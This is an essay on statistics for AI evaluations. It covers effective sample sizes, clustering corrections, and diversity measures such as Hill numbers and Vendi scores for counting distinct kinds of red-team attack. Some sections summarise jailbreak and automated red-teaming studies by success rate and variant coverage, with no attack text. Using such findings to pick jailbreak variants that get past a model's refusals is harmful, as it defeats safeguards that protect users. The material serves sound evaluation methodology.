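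Counts from different measurements may not be in the same unit. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* groups responses by three rules, depending on what each measurement needs, and gives no pooled sample size because counts in different units cannot be added. The usual symbol, "n_eff", also causes some confusion. In HiBayES and similar software, it means the number of independent draws that the fitting algorithm's output is equivalent to, which can be in the thousands for an evaluation with 40 results.

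### Four prompts or some number of responses

Kaur would publish both the count and an interval. The reporting template Kaur proposed in July 2026 has 22 fields, including rho, the effective count, the unit that counts as a trial, the exact numbers of trials and failures, and the number of responses per prompt. It also includes two upper bounds on the failure rate. One is the exact binomial bound computed from the nominal numbers, which ignores correlation and is too low when items in a family tend to pass or fail together. The other allows for correlation, through a beta-binomial model or through generalized estimating equations, a regression method that adjusts standard errors for grouping.

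The field for the unit matters because changing the unit can change the claim. Kaur's example is Anthropic's document on Claude 2, which reports four flagged prompts out of 328. With prompts as the trials, Kaur calculates an exact 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent. That interval is useful for estimating how many prompts can draw a harmful response within five attempts. But users receive responses, and the rate per response depends on how many of all 1,640 responses were harmful, which is unpublished.

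The document narrows the range of possible totals. If a single harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, and one flagged prompt had two or three, the total was between 5 and 18, or 0.3 to 1.1 percent of responses. With 50 responses per prompt instead of five, the share of flagged prompts could only stay the same or rise, while the expected rate per response would not change. An effective count would not show which rate a developer meant. With the full record, an analyst could average the five outcomes for each prompt and compute the standard error across the 328 averages, as Miller advises for repeated answers.

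Indeed's simulation shows that intervals can miss their target when they are computed from the wrong unit. The intervals were meant to capture the accuracy of a single run, which was 70 percent. When they were computed from the most common answer in three runs, they contained that figure in fewer than 7 percent of trials, because a majority vote is more accurate than a single run.

### What an interval leaves out

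People who prefer a count can reply that an interval's width depends on the test's result as well as its quality. Suppose a second model fails on 1 percent of the developer's 500 prompts, with the same rho. Its standard error is 1.8 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for the first model. A reader comparing the two reports might think the second test was more thorough, but both tests used the same prompts, which were equivalent to 32 independent ones each time.

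An interval also doesn't show why it is wide. A standard error of 5.3 points could come from 32 unrelated prompts or from 500 prompts in ten templates. An evaluator needs more prompts in the first case and more templates in the second. Miller's suggested table helps by listing the numbers of questions and clusters, but readers still can't see how much the clusters matter. By Miller's measured ratios, DROP's 9,622 questions are equivalent to about 1,030 independent ones, and RACE-H's 3,498 to about 2,900. DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but is equivalent to about a third as many independent ones, which few people would guess from the two standard errors.

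The complaint about fractions is also weaker than it looks, because some interval formulas accept a fractional sample size. Anglin's intervals for grouped texts used one from a 1998 paper on surveys, although Bowyer and colleagues had written that they knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for grouped data.

Readers can calculate the count from the failure rate p and its clustered standard error by dividing p(1 − p) by the square of that standard error. Getting an interval from the rate and the count is harder, because the reader must also choose an interval method and find out how many families there were. That favours publishing the interval first and the count beside it. *Who Gets Named* took a similar approach, reporting an effective size of 407 but using a multilevel model for its main analysis and generalized estimating equations as a check. It is unclear which figure readers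 would use better. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* included no user study and leaves open whether people would heed even well-calibrated uncertainty when making decisions.

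## The case for counting distinct kinds of attack

The effective count and the interval both describe the precision of a failure rate. Many red teams instead want a list of the ways a model can fail. Suppose the developer with 500 prompts in ten templates adds one prompt of an eleventh kind, and the model gives a harmful answer. The failure rate rises from 10.0 to 10.2 percent, and the effective count from 31.8 to 32.0. Readers would hardly notice these changes, although the eleventh kind of attack might work every time.

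On this view, a red team should report how many distinct kinds of attack it tried and how many of those kinds succeeded. The main reason is that a high success rate may come from exploiting the same weakness repeatedly. He, Mitra and colleagues (2026) make this point in *ASPIRE*, which describes an automated system for testing AI agents, and therefore also measure how varied the discovered weaknesses are.

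### Three counts of ten kinds

A bare number of kinds can mislead as well. The lopsided version of the developer's evaluation, with 410 prompts of one kind and ten of each of the others, does cover ten kinds, but nine of them make up only 18 percent of the test. Ecologists have the same difficulty with a forest that contains ten species of tree, nine of them rare. Their usual answer is a family of counts called Hill numbers, after the ecologist Mark Hill, who proposed them in 1973. If πᵢ is the share of attacks that belong to kind i, the Hill number of order q is

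D_q = (Σ πᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q)).

A higher order gives more weight to common kinds. At order 0, every kind counts as one, however rare, so the lopsided evaluation scores 10. Ecologists call this number richness.

At order 1 the exponent would require dividing by zero, but as the order approaches 1 the formula approaches exp(−Σ πᵢ ln πᵢ), the exponential of the Shannon entropy. The large kind contributes 0.163 to the entropy and the nine small ones together contribute 0.704, so the result is 2.4.

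The order-2 Hill number is 1 / Σ πᵢ². The sum is the chance that two attacks, drawn at random with replacement, are of the same kind. Here it is 0.82² + 9 × 0.02², or 0.676, so the Hill number is 1.5. With 50 prompts of each kind, all three numbers would be 10.

He et al. use two related indices that run from 0 to 1, a normalised Shannon entropy and the Gini-Simpson index, which is 1 − Σ πᵢ². Such indices are harder to compare than Hill numbers. When the number of equally common kinds doubles from 10 to 20, the Gini-Simpson index rises only from 0.90 to 0.95, while the Hill number also doubles from 10 to 20.

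A success rate should be reported with a count of distinct kinds of attack, because an attacker can succeed more often while its successful attacks become less varied. In an experiment at Microsoft, described in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained one language model to attack another and sorted the successful attacks into seven styles. Between the first three batches of training attacks and the last three, the number of successes rose about tenfold, from 541 to 5,616, and the share of the most common style rose from 53 to 63 percent. The order-2 Hill number calculated from Tava's shares, which is the effective number of styles, fell from 2.9 to 2.3.

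### Census size as a richness

Population geneticists face a similar choice between counts. In *Population Size in Evolutionary Biology Is More Than the Effective Size*, Mergeay (2024) argues that census size is a richness, because every potential parent counts once. Effective size is a diversity of order 2, because it falls when a few parents produce most of the offspring. In a stable population whose members carry one gene copy each, census size equals effective size times the variance in offspring number. Converting one size to the other requires knowing how uneven reproduction is.

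Mergeay illustrates this with the alleles of a single gene. Two populations in the paper's table have an effective number of alleles (the order-2 Hill number) of exactly 2.0. One has two alleles at 50 percent each, and the other has five, at 68, 16, 10, 4 and 2 percent. A biologist who looked only at the effective number would consider the two populations equal, but the second has more alleles that selection could act on.

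Attackers also exert a form of selection. Once they learn that an unusual attack works, they use it more, so a kind that made up 2 percent of a test may later make up most of the attacks a model receives. Such a kind barely changes an order-2 count, but it adds one to richness, just as a common kind does.

Mergeay also shows that some predictions need both the effective size and the census size. In an ideal population of 100, a new neutral allele present as a single copy should disappear after about 18.6 generations. If the effective size is still 100 but the census size is 1,000, it should disappear after 2.8 generations. The larger population also produces ten times as many new mutations.

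The match between effective size and order-2 diversity is looser than Mergeay's wording suggests. A Hill number cannot exceed the richness, yet Waples's 100 animals had an effective size of 199 when each left exactly two offspring. Mergeay accounts for this by counting gene copies, of which those animals have 200. But for single-copy organisms, Mergeay's formula gives an infinite effective size when every parent leaves exactly one offspring. The analogy therefore fails when reproduction is more even than expected by chance. Mergeay's practical conclusion needs only the weaker, correct claim that the two sizes contain different information.

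### Kinds that resemble one another

A plain Hill number treats any two attacks as either the same kind or wholly different. Leinster's book *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) sets out a correction that Leinster and Christina Cobbold published in 2012. They add a matrix Z that holds the similarity of every pair of kinds, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The diversity of order 2 becomes

D₂ = 1 / (πᵀZπ),

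the reciprocal of the average similarity between two individuals drawn at random.

Correcting for similarity can reverse a comparison. Ecologists counted six related species of butterfly in the canopy and the understorey of a rain forest in Ecuador. If we treat the species as having nothing in common, the order-2 diversity is 3.7 in the canopy and 3.2 in the understorey. But 72 percent of the canopy butterflies belong to three species of one genus. If we assign a similarity of 0.5 to species of the same genus, the diversity falls to 2.4 in the canopy and 2.8 in the understorey.

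This formula has the same form as the variance count. If we treat each of the developer's 500 prompts as a separate kind with a share of 1/500, and use the correlation between two prompts' outcomes as their similarity, then πᵀZπ equals the quadratic form wᵀRw, and the diversity is 31.8.

The same substitution shows that the plain Hill number assumes attacks of the same kind always share an outcome and attacks of different kinds are independent. Under that assumption, the variance count for the lopsided evaluation is 1.5. With a rho of 0.3, it is 4.9. People who count kinds and people who match variances can therefore use the same formula, but they disagree about what to put in the matrix. An ecologist may choose genetic similarity, shared traits or position in the evolutionary tree, depending on the question. A red team could compare attacks by wording, style or intended harm. The variance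 count requires the correlation between outcomes, which similar wording may or may not predict.

### Two diversities of order 2

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, bring similarity into the Hill number of order 1 by a different route. They divide the similarity matrix by the number of items and compute its eigenvalues. For a correlation matrix, each eigenvalue is the share of the total variance that belongs to one pattern of results, and the patterns are uncorrelated with one another. The eigenvalues λᵢ add up to one, so they can take the place of the shares πᵢ:

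Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

The score is 1 if all items are identical and n if no two have anything in common. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), a survey of diversity measures, likewise interprets the score as an effective number of unique elements.

Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, extend the idea to every order. They prove that when items fall into wholly distinct kinds and the items within each kind are identical, the eigenvalues equal the shares of the kinds and the scores become ordinary Hill numbers. At order 2, the score is 1 / Σ λᵢ², which physicists call the participation ratio.

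The correlation matrix of the developer's ten equal templates has ten eigenvalues of 0.0314, one for each template, and 490 of 0.0014. Its Vendi score is 269. The participation ratio and Leinster and Cobbold's order-2 diversity both extend the same Hill number, but for this matrix the participation ratio is 92 and the order-2 diversity is 31.8.

The two measures differ because the variance count is the reciprocal of the average correlation in the matrix, while the participation ratio is the reciprocal of the average squared correlation. Squaring leaves the ones on the diagonal unchanged but turns every 0.3 into 0.09, so moderate correlations count for much less. If rho were 1, both measures would give 10.

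The participation ratio counts all the separate patterns in which the 500 results can vary. Many of these patterns are differences in which prompts within a template fail, and they cancel when the developer adds up the failures. The failure rate depends only on the total, and most of the variation in the total comes from what the prompts of a template share. A developer who used 92 as the number of independent prompts would report a standard error of 3.1 points when the correct one is 5.3.

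| Measure | Ten kinds of 50 | One of 410, nine of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Richness (order 0) | 10 | 10 |
| Hill number of order 1 | 10 | 2.4 |
| Hill number of order 2 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Variance count, rho 0.3 | 31.8 | 4.9 |
| Participation ratio, rho 0.3 | 92 | 16 |
| Vendi score, rho 0.3 | 269 | 178 |

Pasarkar and Dieng recommend low-order scores for measuring diversity and the infinite-order score, which is the reciprocal of the largest eigenvalue, for detecting duplicates. For equal families, the infinite-order score is 31.8, the same as the variance count. This supports the complaint that a variance count mainly measures repetition rather than variety.

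### Six scores and fewer than two dimensions

The participation ratio is better suited to estimating how many different things a set of tests can show about models. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) compute it from tables of results with one row per task and one column per model. They subtract each task's average to remove differences in difficulty, then analyse the remaining variation. A ratio of 1 means a single pattern accounts for all the differences between models.

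The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, gives each model six benchmark scores. Across 4,576 models, the participation ratio of those scores was 1.66. Two of the benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, rank the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96, and removing MMLU-Pro changed the ratio by less than 0.02. Removing IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, changed it by 0.30, more than removing any other benchmark.

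Sha and Zhao's results are evidence against counting kinds by their labels. The 14 academic subjects in MMLU-Pro have a ratio of 1.1, while BigCodeBench, a programming test with a single label, has a ratio of 29. Topic variety had almost no effect on breadth in samples of 100 BigCodeBench tasks. The ratio was about 18 when Sha and Zhao drew the tasks from one software library and about 19 when they drew them from seven. It fell to about 10 when they chose the tasks with the most similar results.

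They treat the ratio as an upper bound and a screening tool, because pass or fail data inflate it. Only about eight of BigCodeBench's 29 dimensions stood out from what shuffled data would produce. The ratio also depends on which models are in the table. A red team that tests only one model cannot calculate it from its own results, because the correlations describe how tasks separate different models.

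### What any variant reaches

A team can also count the requests on which attacks succeed, rather than the attacks themselves. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) observe in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that many attacks have adjustable settings and that papers often report only the best setting's success rate. They propose union coverage, the share of requests on which at least one tested variant succeeds.

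They tested two attacks on 100 harmful requests. The best variant of one attack succeeded on 69 percent of requests to one small model, while its variants together reached 88 percent. On a second model, the figures were 75 and 93 percent. The other attack had 36 variants, and the gap was often larger:

| Model | Average variant | Best variant | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 81% | 100% |
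| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 52% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 17% | 43% |

A developer who knew only the best variant's result on Llama-3.1-8B would miss more than half of the requests that some variant could reach.

Union coverage resembles a richness measure because a request counts once whether one variant succeeds on it or all 36 do. Coverage can rise but never fall as a team adds variants, so two coverage figures are comparable only if the teams made similar numbers of attempts.

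It may also count chance successes as evidence of variety. After one round against Mistral-7B, three variants of the first attack had succeeded on 19, 17 and 24 percent of requests. At least one variant had succeeded on 48 percent, close to the 49 percent expected if their successes were independent. The variants may exploit different weaknesses, or success on a given request may be partly random, in which case three runs of a single variant could have succeeded on about as many requests. Maple and colleagues ran each variant only once, so their results fit both explanations.

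### Many kinds and an unknown rate

A more basic limit is that a count of kinds doesn't bound the failure rate. Suppose one model fails on 1 percent of attacks of each of ten kinds, and another fails on every attack of one kind and resists the other nine. The first model has ten weaknesses to the second's one, but with equal numbers of each kind, it fails on 1 percent of attacks and the second fails on 10 percent. If attackers learn which kind works on the second model, its failure rate could approach 100 percent.

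Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, make the same objection to counting software bugs. Ten bugs behind an obscure menu may affect fewer people than one on the sign-in screen. They propose to estimate the chance that the next user encounters an unreported bug by dividing the number of bugs reported exactly once by the number of reports. I. J. Good published this estimator in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

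The estimator would give the developer a meaningless answer. Every kind in the lopsided evaluation has at least ten prompts, so no kind appears exactly once, and the estimated chance of meeting an eleventh kind is zero. But the developer chose the ten kinds and the number of prompts for each, so these counts contain no information about what attackers will try. The method needs a random sample from the population of interest, such as attacks that real users have sent.

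Even with such a sample, the "upper bound" in the title holds only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3 percent and the true chance averaged 27.7 percent, but the estimate was too low in 47 percent of the samples. The estimate also covers only unseen kinds of attack, while a model's failure rate includes the known kinds that still work. *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as a search for new species, uses one set of estimators for the number of species and another for the chance of discovering a new one.

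### Different words and the same weakness

All these counts require a rule for deciding when two attacks are the same kind, and most automated rules compare text. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) groups successful attacks whose similarity passes a threshold of 0.7 and reports the number of groups as "unique attacks". Changing the threshold could change that number.

Measures of text diversity also give conflicting results. *RedTopic* (2025) compared methods of generating attacks and found that those organised by topic covered more topics but, with one exception, barely varied their wording, because they relied on elaborate templates. Most other methods varied the wording but kept to a few topics. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that text that is varied, as measured by a language model's numerical representations of sentences, does not necessarily vary in attack style or type of harm.

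Tava mainly used a textual measure of this kind, the average distance between attacks written for the same request. It fell to between 61 and 63 percent of its starting value. The attacks had also grown longer, and among attacks of similar length the figure was 68 to 72 percent. Tava notes that paraphrases of a single template can differ enough to pass a near-duplicate filter, so the number of templates in use remained unknown.

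A red team that reports how many kinds of attack it ran should also state the rule it used to separate them and list the number of attacks of each kind. Readers can calculate every Hill number from that list. If attacks of different kinds have independent outcomes, readers can also calculate the variance count from the list and an estimate of rho.

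## Whether one evaluation has one effective size

The developer's 500 prompts have an effective count of 31.8 if the ten templates are a sample from a far larger pool and the developer wants the failure rate across that pool. If only these ten templates matter, the same 500 results are worth 714 independent prompts. Anyone who reports a single count therefore has to say which failure rate it applies to. Geneticists have the same difficulty, because one population can have more than one effective size.

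### Two parents and a thousand offspring

The variance effective size matches drift, while the inbreeding effective size matches the chance that two offspring share a parent. Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, apply both to habits and skills that people learn from one another. They give the formulas for organisms with a single copy of each gene. If N parents have k offspring on average, with a variance of s² in offspring number, then

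variance size = (N − 1)k² / s²,

inbreeding size = (Nk − 1) / (k − 1 + s²/k).

In a population of constant size, k is 1 and both formulas reduce to (N − 1) / s². Their results can differ widely when the population grows or shrinks. Deffner and colleagues imagine two parents, one with allele A and one with allele B, who produce a large number of offspring at random. Among 1,000 offspring, about 500 will carry each allele, give or take 16. The allele frequencies hardly change, so the variance size is 1,000. But any two offspring have an even chance of sharing a parent, as they would in an ideal population of two, so the inbreeding size is 2. With 1,000 parents and ten offspring, the variance size is 10 and the inbreeding size is 1,000.

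Automated red-teaming resembles the case of two parents with many offspring, because a few seeds produce many variants. If a program makes 5,000 variants and picks one of 20 seeds at random for each, that round has a variance effective size of 5,000 and an inbreeding effective size of 20.

The developer's ten templates are a more extreme case. Each has exactly 50 prompts, so s² is zero and the variance size is infinite. Suppose every prompt copies its template's outcome. If three of the ten templates fail, exactly 150 of the 500 prompts fail. The failure rate is 30 percent among both templates and prompts, because going from one to the other adds no random variation. The inbreeding size is 499 / 49, or 10.2, because the prompts still come from only ten templates.

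A developer who applied the variance formula literally would conclude that ten equal templates were as good as any number of independent prompts. This problem largely disappears when families are very unequal. In the lopsided evaluation, where 410 of the 500 prompts come from one template, the variance size is 1.6 and the inbreeding size is 1.5.

*The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation* (Waples, 2024) recommends the inbreeding size for practical work, partly because the variance size is very sensitive to how biologists sample the offspring. In species that produce very many young, a biologist who counts juveniles can get a variance size that is much too large. In one hypothetical case, ten parents have between five and ten offspring each. Their inbreeding size is 10.1, but the variance formula for organisms with paired gene copies gives about 39.

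### Ten templates or every template

The literal variance formula starts from the failure rate of the ten templates. Most developers want to know about the pool the templates came from, which is one generation further back. Chance then affects the result both when the developer writes the templates and when a program fills them in. The effective count is defined as p(1 − p) / V in either case. But V is the variance across repetitions of the evaluation, which is undefined until the developer decides what a repetition would change.

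With a rho of 0.3, 30 percent of the variance in outcomes lies between templates and 70 percent lies between prompts from the same template. The developer averages over ten templates and 500 prompts, so

V = p(1 − p) × (0.3/10 + 0.7/500).

If each repetition used ten new templates, both terms would apply, so the bracket would equal 0.0314 and n_e would be 31.8. If each repetition kept the ten templates and changed only the requests inside them, the first term would be zero. The bracket would then equal 0.7/500, and n_e would be 714. At a failure rate of 10 percent, the standard error would be 5.3 percentage points with new templates and 1.1 with the same templates.

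The count can exceed the number of prompts because the developer took exactly 50 from each template. If the developer had drawn 500 at random from everything the ten templates could produce, some templates would have supplied more prompts than others, and n_e would be 500. Taking equal numbers removes the error caused by this imbalance, as equal family sizes do in genetics.

These two counts correspond to the two effective sizes in genetics. If prompts always copied their template's outcome, rho would be 1. The count for ten fixed templates would then be unlimited, like the variance size, and the count for a large pool would be 10, almost the same as the inbreeding size. (The small difference arises because the inbreeding formula compares only pairs of different prompts.)

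Some pools lie between these extremes. Suppose that M templates exist in all and the developer picked ten of them at random. The first term in the bracket shrinks by a factor of 1 − 10/M, because the error comes only from templates that the developer didn't test. If the templates differ from one another by the same amount in every pool, the results are as follows:

| Templates in the pool | Effective count | Standard error (points) |
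|---|---|---|
| 10 | 714 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 156 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 61 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 35 | 5.1 |
| Unlimited | 31.8 | 5.3 |

Two untested templates are enough to reduce the count from 714 to 156. A developer who uses 714 should be confident that the ten templates are the whole pool.

The pool can also be narrower than ten templates and contain only the 500 prompts. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) recommends this choice for results on a fixed, published benchmark. A repetition would use the same prompts, so differences in their difficulty add no sampling error, and only randomness in the model's answers does. Intervals designed for a sample of prompts can still be valid for a fixed set, but they are wider than necessary. If the model always gave the same answers, there would be no sampling error and the effective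 count would again be unlimited.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving theory test with published questions, where a learner needs to know only the answers to those questions. Wang adds that on most evaluations people care about the ability the questions are meant to measure, so the choice of questions still matters.

### What the sample cannot show

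Economists have had a similar argument about when to cluster standard errors. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue that the decision depends on how researchers drew the sample and, in an experiment, how they assigned the treatment. Correlation within clusters, they argue, doesn't settle it. They disagree with the many economists who clustered whenever it made a difference, assuming that a larger standard error could do no harm.

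Their example is a simulated population of ten million, divided into 100 clusters. A treatment raised the outcome by one unit in half the clusters and lowered it by one in the others, so the average effect was zero. They drew about 100,000 members at random and repeated this 10,000 times. The ordinary 95 percent intervals contained zero 95 percent of the time. The clustered standard errors were about seven times as large, and their intervals contained zero practically every time. Every sample included all 100 clusters, but the clustered formula allowed for other clusters that did not exist. If the 100 clusters had been a random draw from 1,000, the clustered errors would have been right and the ordinary ones would have been too small.

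Abadie and colleagues stress that researchers can't tell from the sample alone which situation they are in. The developer's 500 results would look the same whether ten templates existed or ten thousand. Choosing between 714 and 31.8 requires knowing how the developer obtained the templates and what the failure rate will be used for.

The final version of the paper, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022), shows how much this choice can matter in real data. In a sample of 2.6 million people from the 2000 US census, they estimated how much more people with some college education earned. Clustering by state raised the standard error from 0.0012 to 0.0269, although the data covered every state. A new formula that accounted for that coverage gave 0.0035.

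Survey statisticians call groups strata if the sample includes all of them, and clusters if it includes only some. The 14 academic subjects in MMLU-Pro are strata for someone who wants the average score on those subjects. Templates are strata for a developer who reruns the same ten after every update to check that nothing has got worse.

For most safety claims, it is better to treat the templates as clusters, because attackers can write new ones. A developer's claim that a model resists role-play attacks, for example, covers role-play templates that nobody has written yet. The lower count is therefore the safer default, although using it still means treating the developer's templates as a random sample of the ones attackers could write, which they rarely are.

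### When one size is enough

After choosing the pool, an evaluator still has to choose which property of the evaluation the count should match. In *Protein evolution depends on multiple distinct population size parameters*, Platt, Weber and Liberles (2018) point out that two observations of the same population can imply different effective sizes. The size that predicts how fast an allele's frequency changes may not predict the chance that a new allele eventually takes over. They conclude that biologists should always state which observation an effective size describes.

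*On the eigenvalue effective size of structured populations* (Hössjer, 2014) lists five effective sizes. One of them, the eigenvalue size, matches the long-run rate at which a population loses genetic variation. It equals the inbreeding and variance sizes in simple populations of constant size where all parents have the same reproductive prospects, but it can differ from them when there are two sexes.

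A single effective size is enough when a population's family tree has the same random pattern as an ideal population's, apart from its speed. The lines of descent of two gene copies, traced back through the generations, merge when they reach the same ancestor. In an ideal population of N copies, this takes N generations on average, and the tree for a sample of copies follows a random pattern called Kingman's coalescent. Many less ideal populations, including some with unequal numbers of males and females, follow the same pattern but merge faster or slower. If lines merge c times as fast, the coalescent effective size is N / c, and it gives correct predictions for every statistic that depends only on the tree.

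In *On the meaning and existence of an effective population size*, Sjödin, Kaj and colleagues argue that an effective size is meaningful only when this condition holds. A population may have an inbreeding effective size and still behave unlike an ideal population in every other respect.

The condition fails for a population whose groups seldom interbreed. Two copies from the same group usually share a recent ancestor, while copies from different groups share a distant one. Compared with the standard tree, the recent branches are too short and the older ones too long, so no single change of speed can correct both. With enough migration, the groups blend and the population has a single effective size again. In simulations by Sjödin and colleagues, a population of 1,000 in two groups looked undivided when at least one in 100 moved between groups each generation. For a population of 10,000, one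 in 1,000 was enough.

They found a similar pattern in populations whose size fluctuates at random. Fast fluctuations average out to a single effective size, and if the changes are very slow, the present size can be used instead. At intermediate speeds there is no single effective size.

Templates divide an evaluation into groups in much the same way. When rho is 1, a count of ten would reproduce every property of the observed failure rate, and when rho is zero, a count of 500 would. When rho is 0.3, a count of 31.8 reproduces the variance, but other properties, such as the chance of seeing no failures, may correspond to different counts.

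In *Extensions of the coalescent effective population size*, Wakeley and Sargsyan (2009) reply to Sjödin and colleagues that genetic data may not be enough to rule out the standard tree, even where no coalescent size exists in the mathematical sense. This is a weaker reason to accept a single count for an evaluation, because developers usually know which prompt came from which template and can see how the failures are grouped.

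### Other questions about the same prompts

Suppose the developer wants to know whether translating a request makes the model more likely to comply. If each template has 25 requests in English and 25 in translation, the template's own effect is the same in both groups and cancels. As long as translation changes the failure rate by about the same amount in every template, the 500 prompts count as 714 independent ones for this comparison, even if the templates are a sample from a large pool. If the developer had instead used five templates in English and translated the other five, differences between templates would not cancel, and the 500 prompts would count as 31.8 independent ones.

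*Who Gets Named* compares languages on the nine of its prompts that had an exact translation. Four models answered both versions of each prompt five times. They named an individual in 66 of 180 responses to the English prompts and 28 of 180 to the translations. The p-value is 0.000007 if all 360 responses are treated as independent, but 0.074 after correcting for a design effect of 6.5, so the evidence for a difference between languages is suggestive at best.

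The design effect also varied between the markets in the study. The 600 responses about Poland had a design effect of 2.31, which makes them worth about 260 independent responses. The 780 about the Baltic states had a design effect of 8.86 and were worth only 88. The overall count of 407 would be a poor guide to the precision of either market's rate.

Different outcomes can have different counts too. Deffner and colleagues note that each cultural trait may have its own effective size, even within one population, because people may learn each trait differently. Similarly, if a developer scores the same responses for harmful content and for factual errors, the template may strongly affect one and barely affect the other, and each failure rate will need its own rho.

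### Two models on the same prompts

When two models answer the same prompts, the usual correction for correlation can make the estimated error worse. The variance of the difference between their failure rates is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

In a paired comparison, both models answer the same prompts. If prompts that succeed against model A also tend to succeed against model B, the covariance is positive, and the difference has a smaller error than it would if each model had answered a separate set of similar prompts.

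Suppose the developer runs a second model on the same 500 prompts, both models have failure rates near 10 percent and a rho of 0.3, and their outcomes are related only through the templates. If the templates that work on one model are no more likely to work on the other, the standard error of the difference between their failure rates is 7.5 points. It is 2.8 points if the templates' effects on the two models have a correlation of 0.9, and 1.6 points if the effects are identical. Two separate sets of 500 unrelated prompts would give 1.9 points, which is also the error without a correction for the design effect. When the effects are identical, that uncorrected error is already too large, and the correction would increase it further.

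*Who Gets Named* notes this problem, compares the four models within each prompt, and warns that the usual correction would go in the wrong direction. The differences between models were large. Grok 4.5 named an individual in 38.0 percent of its responses and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 9.3 percent, and a test that shuffled the outcomes within each prompt gave a p-value below 0.0001.

However, the author did not apply this rule consistently. A second outcome was whether a response named someone from a list of 939 professionals. For this outcome, the author reported a comparison of the models with the usual correction, which reduced the test statistic from 12.4 to 2.05 and gave a p-value of 0.56 instead of about 0.006.

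Pairing often helps on ordinary benchmarks. Wang compared many pairs of models on public tests and found that the variance of the difference is usually close to p(1 − p) / n, where p is the accuracy of one model. For models of similar accuracy, two separate sets of n questions would give twice that variance, so 500 shared questions compare two models about as precisely as two separate sets of 1,000 questions each.

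Wang's example is HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems. For two models that each solve about half of them, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points if the analyst ignores the pairing and 4 if the analyst uses it. Averaging many answers to each problem can reduce the standard error to one or two points, because much of the remaining error comes from randomness in the answers.

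Pairing doesn't remove all the correlation within templates. In the developer's example, the templates' effects on the two models would need a correlation above 0.98 for the error to fall below the 1.9 points that unrelated prompts would give. At any lower correlation, some templates favour one model over the other, and each of them affects all 50 of its prompts, so an analyst who assumed independence would underestimate the error.

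In Miller's method for paired comparisons, the analyst subtracts one model's score from the other's on every prompt and computes the clustered standard error of those differences, so there is no need to guess how much cancels. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that a multilevel model can give the same variance if questions are equally correlated in every family. If only some families contain near-duplicates, Miller's formula still estimates the right variance, while the multilevel model uses one average figure for all families.

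Because the covariance depends on both models, every pair of models may need its own count. Wang makes this point about leaderboards that give each model one error bar based on comparisons with a fixed baseline. If two models are very similar to each other but very different from the baseline, their bars greatly overstate the error in comparing them. Wang found almost no such cases in practice and suggests that models behave alike because their developers train them on similar data with similar methods. Red-team results may be less uniform, because developers who have fixed different weaknesses could have models that fail on quite different templates. Comparing those models would involve a much larger error than Wang's rule suggests.

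## How the correlation between items is measured

An effective count is only as reliable as the value of rho used to compute it. In *The Machine's Internal Clock*, Bao and Srikumar (2026) used 6,684 pairs of short stories generated from 115 templates to test whether language models share human illusions about how long events last. They warn that stories from one template are not independent, so the effective sample is smaller than the raw count. If the templates were equally large, the 6,684 pairs would count as about 1,000 independent pairs at a rho of 0.1, the value Kaur uses in worked examples, and about 370 at a rho of 0.3.

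Evaluators can estimate rho from outcomes, by checking whether items in the same family pass and fail together more often than chance would explain. They can also infer it from the items themselves, by assuming that prompts with a common origin or similar wording will have similar results.

### Estimating rho from outcomes

Statisticians call rho the intraclass correlation and define it, as Anglin does, as a share of variance:

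rho = variance between families / (variance between families + variance within families).

The variance between families is the variance of their true failure rates, which nobody observes. Five of the developer's ten templates had 28, 11, 6, 3 and 2 failures in 50 prompts each, and the other five had none. The variance of these ten observed rates is 0.0313. Some of it is due to chance, since even ten identical templates would not all produce the same number of failures. The average variance within a template is 0.0631, so chance adds 0.0631 / 50, or 0.0013, to the variance of the observed rates. Subtracting this leaves 0.0300, and rho is 0.0300 / (0.0300 + 0.0631), or 0.32.

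This is the variance-components estimate. It is slightly above the 0.30 implied by the developer's clustered standard error because it divides the squared differences between templates by nine instead of ten. The estimate can be negative if the templates differ less than expected by chance, and analysts usually treat a negative estimate as zero.

### A correlation of 0.9 that is probably 0.2

*DiagnosticIQ*, the test of industrial maintenance knowledge, has the largest correction of any published benchmark of this kind. Its developers generated 5,180 questions from 118 expert-written rules, about 44 per rule, and gave them to 30 models. They report a correlation of 0.87 to 0.91 among questions from the same rule, depending on the model. That makes the design effect about 40 and the effective count between 127 and 133. For a model with 75 percent accuracy, the margin of error grows from 1.2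 to 7.5 percentage points.

Other figures in the same paper are inconsistent with a correlation that high. If rho were 0.9, nearly every rule would have an accuracy close to 0 or 100 percent. But averaged over the models, only 19 percent of rules had an accuracy of at most 10 or at least 90 percent. The standard deviation of accuracy between rules averaged 0.222, which is a variance of 0.049. The total variance at 75 percent accuracy is 0.1875, so rho can be at most about 0.26, even before subtracting the part of the between-rule variance that is due to chance.

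The reported value looks like a different quantity, the reliability of a rule's average score. Reliability is also a ratio of variances, but its denominator contains the variance within a rule divided by the number of questions per rule. With 44 questions, a rho of 0.2 gives a reliability of about 0.9.

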